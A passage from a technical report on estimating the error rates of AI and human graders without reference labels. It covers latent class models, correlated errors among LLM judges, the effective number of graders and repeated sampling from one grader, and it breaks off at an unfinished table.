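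For flag-or-pass verdicts, CARE uses S to divide the graders into three groups with no direct links between them. For each set of three graders, one from each group, it averages the product of their verdicts over the items. These averages form a three-way table, called a tensor. One two-valued confounder, such as length, gives four hidden classes: long failures, short failures, long sound answers and short sound answers. If the groups err independently within each class, the tensor is a sum of four simple products, and decomposing it gives the size of each class and each grader's flag rate in it. This extends the third-moment calculation for three graders to more classes. The method cannot work for normally distributed scores, because their third central moments are zero.

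With four classes, Kruskal's condition requires the groups' ranks to add up to at least 10. CARE uses only each grader's average verdict in each class, so a group's rank cannot exceed its number of graders, and meeting the condition would take a panel of at least ten. A smaller panel could still have a unique solution, but Kruskal's theorem would not guarantee it. More items are also needed when failures are rare. In Zhao and colleagues' proof, the number required grows with the inverse square of the smallest class's share, so a class one-tenth as common needs 100 times as many items.

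The decomposition does not show which factor is quality, so Zhao and colleagues choose the leading eigenvector of L, the direction that accounts for most of the shared variation. They reason that quality affects all graders strongly, while confounders usually have weaker effects or influence only some graders. This rule fails if a confounder has a stronger effect than quality. For example, if length affects every grader's scores more than correctness does, CARE will label length as quality.

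For such cases, they suggest instead either comparing the factors with a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the graders most evenly. The second method would also select length if all the graders prefer long answers to a similar degree.

The guarantee for continuous scores also assumes that the graders' responses to different factors are orthogonal. For two factors, this means that if you multiply each grader's response to one by its response to the other, the products add up to zero. If every grader rewards both quality and length, all the products are positive and the assumption is false. The method tolerates small violations. But if all the graders weigh quality and length in the same proportion, their scores reflect only one combined factor, and no decomposition can separate the two.

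Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks covering continuous scores, binary verdicts and preferences between two answers. They report that it reduced the error of the combined verdicts by up to 26.8 percent compared with existing methods. The maximum reduction would lower an error of 0.20 to about 0.15. The tests measure how well CARE estimates the quality of individual items, so they do not show whether it estimates prevalence or the graders' error rates accurately.

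### Different explanations for the same verdicts

Models with different dependence structures can fit the same verdicts equally well but give different error rates. Suppose a second human, as accurate as A, joins A, B and C. Each human errs independently of all the other graders, while B and C share mistakes as before. An evaluator who knows this can recover all the true values by applying the three-grader formulas to the two humans and B, then to the two humans and C.

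Another evaluator might assume that the two humans share mistakes, perhaps because they had the same training, and that the AI graders err independently. The table shows what each evaluator would conclude with unlimited data.

| Quantity | AI graders share mistakes (true) | Humans share mistakes (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 13.4% |
| Sensitivity of each human | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.90 | 0.97 |
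| Sensitivity of C | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Specificity of each human | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Specificity of C | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Both models have 11 unknowns and reproduce all 15 free frequencies exactly. In the false model, 31 percent of the items classified as failures are actually sound. The humans tend to flag the real failures in this class and pass the sound items, so their verdicts are correlated, and this correlation appears in the model as shared mistakes. The estimated correlations between the humans' errors, 0.49 among failures and 0.10 among sound items, are not implausible.

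Unlike more items, a fifth grader who errs independently of both pairs would let the evaluator tell which model is right. The humans, the AI graders and the fifth grader would form three independent groups, which is enough to determine the two classes under Kruskal's condition. The evaluator could then see which pair's errors are related within each class.

Albert and Dodd showed more generally that a model with the wrong dependence structure can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which structure is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, concludes from such studies that the random-effects model and the finite mixture model are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

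Erosheva and Joutard's analysis of chlamydia tests shows how large the differences can be. Their data contain six test results for each of 4,583 women. In the table, lower χ² and G² values indicate a better fit, and χ² includes only patterns that occurred more than once. The prevalences follow from the estimated error rates and the observed flag rates.

| Model | χ² | G² | Sensitivity, GenProbe | Sensitivity, Abbott | Sensitivity, culture | Implied prevalence |
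|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 605 | 180 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 3.7% |
| Random effect | 49 | 42 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 4.2% |
| Finite mixture | 49 | 76 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 3.5% |

The independence model clearly fits worst, but its sensitivity estimates for GenProbe and Abbott lie between those of the other two models. Rejecting it therefore doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low. The random-effects model implies about 190 infected women and the finite mixture model about 160. The random-effects model's additional cases must be mostly among women with few or no positive tests, where the test results provide the least evidence.

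The two dependence models fit equally well by χ², but the random-effects model fits better by G². Such disagreement is a known problem when many patterns are rare, and here only 35 of the 64 possible patterns occurred. *Diagnostic test analyses in search of their gold standard* reports that adding tests spreads the data over more patterns, so statistics that should agree in large samples diverge, and eventually the fitting algorithm fails to converge. Larger panels therefore need more items.

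Erosheva and Joutard simulated results for 4,000 people from a random-effects model with a true sensitivity of 0.90. The random-effects and finite mixture models fitted the data almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −5,062.6 and −5,064.2, but estimated the average sensitivity at 0.94 and 0.88 respectively. With 1,000 people, the finite mixture model fitted slightly better, even though the data came from the random-effects model.

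Albert and Dodd recommend reporting the range of estimates from several models. This shows readers how much the estimates depend on the model, but the range may not include the true value. For example, Erosheva and Joutard generated data for 4,000 people from a finite mixture model with a true sensitivity of 0.90, and four models, including the correct one, estimated it at 0.84 to 0.86. Knowing the true labels for a small share of cases helps more. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of a later paper by Albert and Dodd, it makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence structure.

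### Looking for shared mistakes

Analysts usually fit the independence model first and look for signs that it is wrong. Residual correlations, the observed correlations between pairs of graders minus those that the fitted model predicts, should be close to zero. The G² and χ² statistics compare the observed count O of each verdict pattern with the expected count E:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E), χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

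Posterior predictive checks are a Bayesian alternative. The analyst draws error rates and a prevalence from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. If graders B and C flagged 120 items in common in the real data but almost never more than 100 in the simulations, the model does not explain their agreement.

Information criteria score a model by its fit, with a penalty for each parameter it estimates. One can fit the model with and without a dependence term and keep the version with the better score. A likelihood ratio test can also compare the two versions. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that this kind of test requires more than three diagnostic tests.

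None of these methods can detect dependence in the saturated model for three graders. When the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, the residual correlations, G² and χ² are all zero, and data sets simulated from it resemble the real one. Information criteria would even favour the independence model, because adding dependence terms increases the penalty without improving the fit. Even with more graders, these methods cannot identify kinds of items that all the graders tend to misjudge.

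Okkaoglu and colleagues (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases, and measured how often three checks detected that the independence model was wrong. They counted the residual-correlation check as detecting this if the 95 percent credible interval for any pair of tests excluded zero.

| Data sets | Residual correlations | G² | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 65% | 68% |
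| 500 people | 59% | 42% | 51% |
| 5,000 people | 87% | 81% | 81% |
| Prevalence of 20% | 66% | 55% | 58% |
| Prevalence of 50% | 82% | 74% | 77% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 67% | 57% | 57% |
| Error correlation of 0.9 | 81% | 72% | 76% |

All of the checks performed worse at the lower prevalence of 20 percent, which is still much higher than the prevalence in many searches for rare failures. The error correlations are also high, so weaker dependence would be harder to detect. The study has no data sets with independent errors, so it does not show how often the checks raise false alarms. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues also found that G² and χ² can have low power in small samples.

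The checks were much worse at identifying which tests shared mistakes. Like residual correlations, versions of G² and χ² calculated for each pair flagged the independent pair far more often than the dependent pair, in about 50 percent of data sets compared with about 10 percent. When the error correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.9, residual correlations flagged the dependent pair in 9 percent of data sets, down from 15, and the independent pair in 74 percent, up from 55.

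Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. In the earlier scenario where all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, residual correlations flagged the independent pair in 99.9 percent of data sets and the dependent pair in 0.1 percent. As with the two humans and two AI graders, a model that attributes the shared errors to the independent pair would reproduce the scenario's long-run frequencies exactly, so no measure of fit could identify the right pair.

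### Letting the data choose the terms

Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) advise against choosing dependence terms from these checks alone. To evaluate log-linear models with terms for pairs of tests, they simulated data from random-effects, covariance and log-linear models. They based the settings on tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, and on Keddie and colleagues' melioidosis simulations.

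When the log-linear model included the correct dependent pairs, its estimates were generally much less biased than the independence model's, even if the data came from a different kind of model. For example, when the leishmaniasis data came from a random-effects model with 2,000 people, the log-linear model overestimated the tests' sensitivities by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points. With 5,000 people, this bias fell by nearly half, while the independence model's bias hardly changed. Even the correct model overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 7 points in the tuberculosis data with 2,000 people.

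Log-linear models are also fast because they use only the count of each verdict pattern. On one data set of 2,000 people, the log-linear model took 1.3 seconds, a covariance model 4.1 seconds and a random-effects model 51 minutes.

If the dependent pairs are unknown, a model can include a term for every pair and use shrinkage priors to pull unnecessary terms toward zero. Okkaoglu and colleagues tried this with a form of the horseshoe prior that AGORA uses for graders' discriminations. They counted a pair as dependent if the 95 percent credible interval for its term excluded zero. The table shows the results with 2,000 people.

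| Setting | Dependence in the data | Real terms found | False terms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | One pair, among infected people | 100% | 13% |
| Leishmaniasis | Two pairs, among infected people | 52% | 0.5% |
| Tuberculosis | Six pairs, among infected people | 47% | 2% |
| Melioidosis | Six pairs, in both classes | 13% | 1% |

The priors missed about half of the real dependence terms in the leishmaniasis and tuberculosis settings, but the accuracy estimates were similar to those from models with the correct dependent pairs. This was partly because the researchers had allowed dependence only among infected people's results. For melioidosis, they allowed it in both classes, and the estimates were considerably more biased, though still better than the independence model's. With 5,000 people, only 43 to 59 percent of these models converged, depending on the prior.

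A model's fit was a poor guide to its bias. In the HIV setting, the independence model's deviance (a measure of misfit) averaged 54 to 79, when a good fit would give about 15, yet its estimates were unbiased. In tuberculosis data generated from a random-effects model, the log-linear model's deviance averaged 34, close to the 31 expected of a good fit, but it overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 11 percentage points.

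## How often AI and human graders make the same mistakes

The bias in a latent class model's accuracy estimates depends on how strongly the graders' errors are correlated, which is hard to judge from how well the model fits the data. Researchers can measure the correlation directly if they have a reference label for each item. Studies that do this for AI graders find strong correlations, even between AI models from different companies. There is much less evidence on whether humans make the same mistakes as AI graders.

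### The effective number of graders

Record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For two graders with error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation between their errors is

φ = [P(both wrong) − e₁e₂] / √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)].

In the earlier example where the invented AI graders B and C shared both kinds of mistake, B was wrong on 10 percent of items, C on 7.5 percent, and both on 3.95 percent. Their φ is therefore (0.0395 − 0.0075) / 0.079 = 0.40.

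If k graders have equal error rates and every pair has the same φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be for independent graders. Their average is therefore only as precise as that of a smaller independent panel. The size of that panel is the effective number of graders:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish developed the formula for survey sampling. If the correlations differ between pairs, φ is their mean. For nine graders with a mean correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

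As the panel grows, the effective number of independent graders approaches 1/φ. At φ = 0.391 this limit is 2.56, and a panel of 100 graders would be equivalent to 2.52 independent ones.

The effective number measures redundancy, not accuracy. A panel of graders who guess independently at random has an effective number equal to its size. φ can also be above zero even if graders err independently within each class. For example, A and C both err more often on failures than on sound items, which gives them a φ of 0.05.

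### Nine AI graders worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on four data sets. In three of these, every item has labels from 100 people. For MNLI and SNLI, the grader decides whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or does neither. For AlphaNLI, the grader chooses the better of two explanations. Kohli divided each of these three sets into thirds by how much the human labels disagreed, drew 1,000 items per set in equal numbers from the thirds, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. For the fourth set, RewardBench, the grader chooses the better of two AI replies, and each of the 1,000 items has a fixed correct answer.

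| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy, Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy, best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

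The last row comes from simulated panels in which each grader keeps its own error rates but votes independently. For the three sets with 100 human labels, the simulation also lets error rates vary with how much humans disagreed about each item. On MNLI, item difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy.

The Dawid–Skene model was less accurate than majority vote on MNLI and slightly more accurate on AlphaNLI. When Kohli weighted the graders by their accuracy, estimated from the reference labels, accuracy on MNLI rose only to 72.2 percent. The best single grader clearly beat majority vote on three of the four data sets, but an evaluator would need reference labels to identify it.

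When all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. They agreed on 319 items and got 29 wrong, an error rate of 9.1 percent, compared with about 0.02 percent under independence. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same label.

Using models from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.389 for models from different families, compared with about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same family. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

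Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Within each of the three true classes on MNLI, the effective number was between 1.85 and 2.40, so differences in difficulty between classes don't fully explain the correlation. This is direct evidence against conditional independence, at least if the reference labels are right.

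### How far the reference can be trusted

The most common human label is not always the correct one. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which human annotators disagreed most. On average, 35 percent of the human annotators chose the panel's answer. Some of these errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Mistakes in the reference can make graders' errors look correlated when they are not. Suppose that graders give yes-or-no verdicts, err independently and are right 90 percent of the time, but the reference is wrong on a random 10 percent of items. Most graders will correctly disagree with the reference on those items, so they will appear to err together. Their measured φ would be 0.39, the same as on MNLI.

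But other results suggest that a faulty reference is not the whole explanation. In this example, a vote of nine graders would match the reference on 90 percent of items, compared with 82 percent for one grader. On MNLI, voting did not improve on the best single grader, and for six of the nine graders, removing that grader alone raised the panel's accuracy. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed on the label. RewardBench, which does not rely on a vote among annotators, had the highest correlation of the four data sets.

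Kohli also estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten humans, about twice the figures for the AI panels. By the formula, this corresponds to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled human labels, so no particular person's errors could be followed from item to item. This method treats annotators as interchangeable, and a group who always misread negation in the same way would be scattered across the simulated panels. Careless annotators also make a panel look more independent, because their random errors lower the correlation. The human labels also came from the same pool that determined the reference.

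### Shared errors across other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Data set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
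| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't apply to flag-or-pass verdicts, since two graders that are both wrong about an item must have given the same verdict. The alternative for those verdicts is to measure how often the graders are wrong on the same items.

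In a regression analysis, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for these factors. An evaluator who picks the most accurate models for a panel may therefore also pick those whose errors are most alike.

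They then used some of the models to grade the others. A grader tended to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company or family. It also underestimated stronger models by rejecting correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. Like Li's study of AI coding agents, this shows that a grader's error rates can depend on which model produced the output.

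*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. For flag-or-pass verdicts without probabilities, observed agreement is the share of items that both graders get right or both get wrong. In the example with shared mistakes, this share is 90.4 percent for B and C, compared with 84 percent for independent graders, so their CAPA is (0.904 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.40.

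Goel and colleagues had nine AI graders mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate graders. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent versus 41 percent). Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

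Newer graders show the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a different kind of AI grader would make different mistakes. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, whereas language models reason before they answer. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

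The analysis covered each decision model's 12 most confident errors, as judged by human labels, on each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers rated on ordered scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Pooling the graders' verdicts did not significantly improve on the most accurate grader. But human disagreement may account for many of the repeated errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters were on items where the raters had disagreed.

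### Whether the model's uncertainty reveals errors

Even if Dawid–Skene does not improve the verdicts, its posteriors could still show which ones to doubt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested this on five benchmarks by fitting the model without reference labels and ranking unseen items by posterior uncertainty. The AUC in the table is the probability that an item the majority got wrong has a more uncertain posterior than one it got right, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

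| Benchmark | AI graders | Majority-vote error rate | AUC of Dawid–Skene uncertainty | Error rate in the half with the lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 0.673 | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 0.674 | 12.2% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 0.730 | 9.3% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 0.640 | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 0.546 | 20.0% |

On most of the benchmarks, the model's uncertainty helps identify wrong verdicts, but many errors remain among the verdicts with the lowest uncertainty. The result for LLMEval² is very imprecise because each test used only 40 items.

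Dawid–Skene assigns the same posterior to all items that received the same verdict from every grader, so it cannot distinguish between them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* therefore proposes a risk score, SCUR, that also uses each grader's stated probabilities and, where available, how much they change when the order of the answers or the rubric changes. Among items with identical verdicts, SCUR had an AUC of 0.693, while Dawid–Skene's was 0.5 by construction. But SCUR would miss an error that every grader makes confidently under every version of the prompt.

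### Do humans share these errors?

Measuring how often a human and an AI grader make the same mistake requires separate verdicts from both and a reference more reliable than either. Validations of AI graders commonly use the human verdict as the reference, so an error that both make counts as a success for the AI.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) comes closer to the necessary design. AI models and human crowdworkers marked errors in texts, and the researchers checked some of the AI annotations by hand. The AI annotations confirmed as correct overlapped with the crowdworkers' annotations by only 24 percent on a strict measure and 51 percent on a looser one. The crowdworkers had therefore missed many real errors that the AI found, or had marked them differently. This suggests that humans and AI can complement each other, but the researchers checked only what the AI had marked, so they could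 not find errors that both had missed.

Forecasts can be checked against actual outcomes rather than anyone's opinion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus questions. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

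The figure overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so surprising events raise the correlation even between perfect forecasters. If two forecasters both correctly give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake.

### Why humans and AI might err together

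An ambiguous rubric can lead even careful graders to different verdicts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues gave three trained examiners and 26 AI graders the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The humans and the AI graders largely agreed on ten answers. The other five responded to a question whose official rubric did not cover answers that reach the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of law. On these five, two examiners gave scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2.

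Of the 26 AI graders, 22 scored at or near the majority's level, three scored between the majority and the stricter examiner, and one came close to the stricter examiner but did not consistently match that examiner's scores. The rubric does not address the disputed point, so neither reading is clearly an error, but a latent class model would count the strict examiner as inaccurate. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that choosing an AI grader for its agreement with a human panel favours the majority reading from the start. The sample is very small, and its contested answers all come from one question.

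Difficult items can also trouble both human and AI graders. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, two AI graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. Human annotators disagreed with each other on 27 percent of the answers where the AI graders disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the AI graders agreed. Disagreement among humans therefore tends to occur on the same answers as disagreement among AI graders, but this does not show that humans and AI make the same mistakes when they agree. Some mistakes were specific to the AI graders, which rejected 25 to 29 percent of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

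A persuasive output might mislead both humans and AI. Rao and Callison-Burch provide indirect evidence that human ratings reflect more than the quality they are supposed to measure. In one data set, human ratings of an AI reply's correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of its overall helpfulness, perhaps because raters gave appealing replies credit for being correct. In another, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68.1 percent of the human labels, and no AI grader did significantly better. But ChatGPT's answers may have been better, and helpful replies are usually correct. A direct test would have humans and AI separately grade answers known to be wrong but written to persuade, and count how often both accept the same one.

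AI graders can also learn human mistakes from their training data. Perplexity trained the Decider on data that included human ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the data sets in the comparison. The Decider matched 63.1 percent of the human labels on that data set, while the three language models matched 39 to 55 percent. Always giving the same score would have matched 60.0 percent. Training on the ratings may have taught the Decider the raters' good and bad habits, but the comparison cannot show whether it learned any of the raters' errors because the same ratings are the reference.

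Spiro found a similar pattern of bias in humans and AI before ChatGPT was available. Across five topics, the average biases of the Metaculus community and the AI models correlated at 0.87, which Spiro interprets as a sign that the models inherited human biases. But five topics are very few, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Both sets of biases were also measured against largely the same outcomes, so if unusually few predicted technologies arrived on time, both humans and AI would appear too optimistic about technology.

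Finally, a human who sees an AI grader's verdict may adopt it. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Community forecasts moved towards the AI models' predictions, but mostly because both moved towards the truth. The remaining influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the AI models and have less reason to copy them than a hurried grader would. A direct test would randomly assign graders to see or not see an AI verdict on items with known labels.

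Rao and Callison-Burch suggest an experiment that could separate two of these causes. Their human raters had the original instructions for each data set, while the AI graders had rewritten rubrics that may have left out some conventions. In the experiment, untrained people would grade with the rewritten rubrics. If they make the same mistakes as the AI graders, the missing conventions are a likely cause. If they don't, the AI graders' shared training becomes a more likely explanation.

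### One human and several similar AI graders

Suppose a panel has one human grader and eight AI graders, all with the same error rate, and the errors of any two AI graders have a correlation of 0.40. The AI graders alone have an effective number of 2.11. The table shows the whole panel's effective number for three assumed correlations between the human's errors and each AI grader's. The best weights are those that minimise the variance of the panel's average error.

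| Human–AI error correlation | Effective number, equal votes | Effective number, best weights | Human's share of the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 3.11 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 2.34 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 11% |

Adding a human whose errors are independent of the AI graders' errors provides the benefit of one full independent grader, but giving the human an equal vote loses about half of that benefit. Adding more AI graders of the same kind could never help as much, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent graders. If the human shares mistakes with the AI graders as often as the AI graders share them with one another, adding the human helps almost not at all.

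The Dawid–Skene model can give the human too little weight instead of too much. Suppose 10 percent of items are failures, and each item has a shared AI verdict, which is "fail" for 85 percent of failures and 5 percent of sound items. Each AI grader gives this shared verdict 93 percent of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, independently of the others. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39, about the same as in Kohli's panel on MNLI. The hypothetical human grader A grades separately from them, with the usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95.

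All nine verdicts are independent given the AI graders' common view, so the model fits perfectly with that view as its latent class. It estimates a prevalence of 13 percent and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.93 for each AI grader, whose true sensitivity is 0.80 and true specificity is 0.89. A's estimated sensitivity is only 0.54, and A's vote gets just over half the weight of one AI grader's. Adding more items or more AI graders of the same kind would not correct these estimates.

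The model would misclassify about 6 percent of items, nearly the same as the common view alone. An evaluator who knew the true error rates would call an item a failure only if both A and the common view flagged it, and would misclassify 3.4 percent. Using the human's grades could therefore remove almost half of the errors, but the model loses most of this benefit.

Now suppose that A sees the AI graders' common view first and copies it on a random half of the items.

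| Quantity | A grades separately | A copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity of A | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Estimated sensitivity of A | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| True specificity of A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Estimated specificity of A | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Lowest possible error rate from combining A with the common view | 3.4% | 4.7% |

Copying greatly raises the model's estimate of A's accuracy, although A's true accuracy hardly changes. It also reduces what A can add to the panel, because A no longer checks the items on which A copies.

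## Repeated verdicts from one AI grader

Independent graders are hard to find, so an evaluator may be tempted to run one AI grader ten times on each item and treat the verdicts as if they came from ten independent graders. A language model's output is partly random, so the same grader may flag an item on one run and pass it on the next.

Running a grader repeatedly helps produce a stable verdict, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of repeated trials on 29 tasks, recommends how many trials to run for this. But estimating error rates requires verdicts whose mistakes are independent. Ten runs of one grader share the same training and prompt, so they may all misread an item in the same way.

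### The binomial latent class model

If one grader's verdicts on an item are independent given its true status, only the number of flags matters. The probability of k flags in n verdicts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × [θSe^k(1 − Se)^(n−k) + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)^k Sp^(n−k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k flags among n verdicts. This is the binomial latent class model. Its three unknowns are the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity. The number of flags can take n + 1 values, which gives n free frequencies, so the evaluator needs at least three verdicts per item. Three are enough if J is positive, a condition that also rules out label swapping.

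*From Stochasticity to Signal* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) proposes a Bayesian latent class model for detecting dissatisfied customers in call transcripts. Its first version presented repeated sampling as a replacement for a gold standard. In a simulation of 1,000 calls with five verdicts each, the model's estimated error rates were 0.159 and 0.105, close to the true values of 0.15 and 0.10. But the simulation generated the verdicts independently, as the model assumes. The revised version tests this assumption on real verdicts and finds that it fails for every grader and prompt.

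### What ten verdicts are worth

In the test, seven open-weight models graded 250 items from VerifyBench, a benchmark in which the grader decides whether a response reaches the right final answer. The main split supplied 150 items, about half of them failures, meaning responses with a wrong final answer. VerifyBench-Hard supplied the other 100, of which 76 were failures.

Each grader judged the items under three prompts. The first was the benchmark's own prompt, which includes the correct answer. The second added a request to rate the item's difficulty. The third left out the correct answer, so the grader had to solve the item itself. Each grader gave ten verdicts per item under each prompt, for a total of 52,500 verdicts.

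Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation by comparing the variance in the share of flags across items with the variance expected if verdicts were independent. Suppose a grader flags 20 percent of sound items on average. With ten independent verdicts per item, the share of flags would have a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 / 10 = 0.016. If the grader instead flagged the same 20 percent of sound items every time and never flagged the rest, the variance would be 0.16, ten times as large, and ten verdicts would provide only as much information as one.

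This ratio of variances, called the design effect, is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item within a true class. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of verdicts, just as for a panel of graders. Zhang and Martinez calculated the ratio separately for right and wrong answers, because when the two are pooled, an accurate grader's verdicts are correlated even if its mistakes are independent.

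On the balanced split, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the grader and the prompt. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.93 and 0.50. Even at 0.50, no number of repeats is worth more than two independent verdicts.

Ten different graders can provide more evidence than repeated verdicts from one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI graders had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent graders. Kohli's nine were worth about two. But the paper's frontier models had an average correlation of 0.56, and ten graders with that correlation would be worth only 1.7. A panel of the strongest models may therefore be little better than one model asked repeatedly, although the comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks.

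Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their correlations apply to other tasks, proprietary models or other sampling settings. They tested one verification task, and their models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They also treated the human labels as true, although errors in such labels can raise the measured correlation. They found some labels that were hard to adjudicate but did not check them systematically.

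### Why the estimated error rates shrink

Zhang and Martinez fitted the binomial model to each of the 42 combinations of grader, prompt and split. They compared its estimates of the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, or 1 − Se) with the rate calculated from the human labels. The model's 95 percent interval did not contain the human-label rate in any of the 42 combinations.

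The binomial model assumes that a grader's mistakes on repeated verdicts for the same item are independent. If the grader wrongly flags sound items 10 percent of the time, the chance that it flags a given sound item ten times in a row is one in ten billion. When many sound items do get ten flags, the model therefore classifies them as failures. It also classifies as sound any failures that the grader always passes. Only split verdicts then count as evidence of error, so the estimated error rate is low despite these repeated mistakes.

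The table shows the effect on the invented AI grader B, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. B grades a very large number of items three times each, and 10 percent of the items are failures. The correlations follow the beta-binomial model described below.

| Correlation between verdicts | Estimated prevalence | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Sum of the two error rates |
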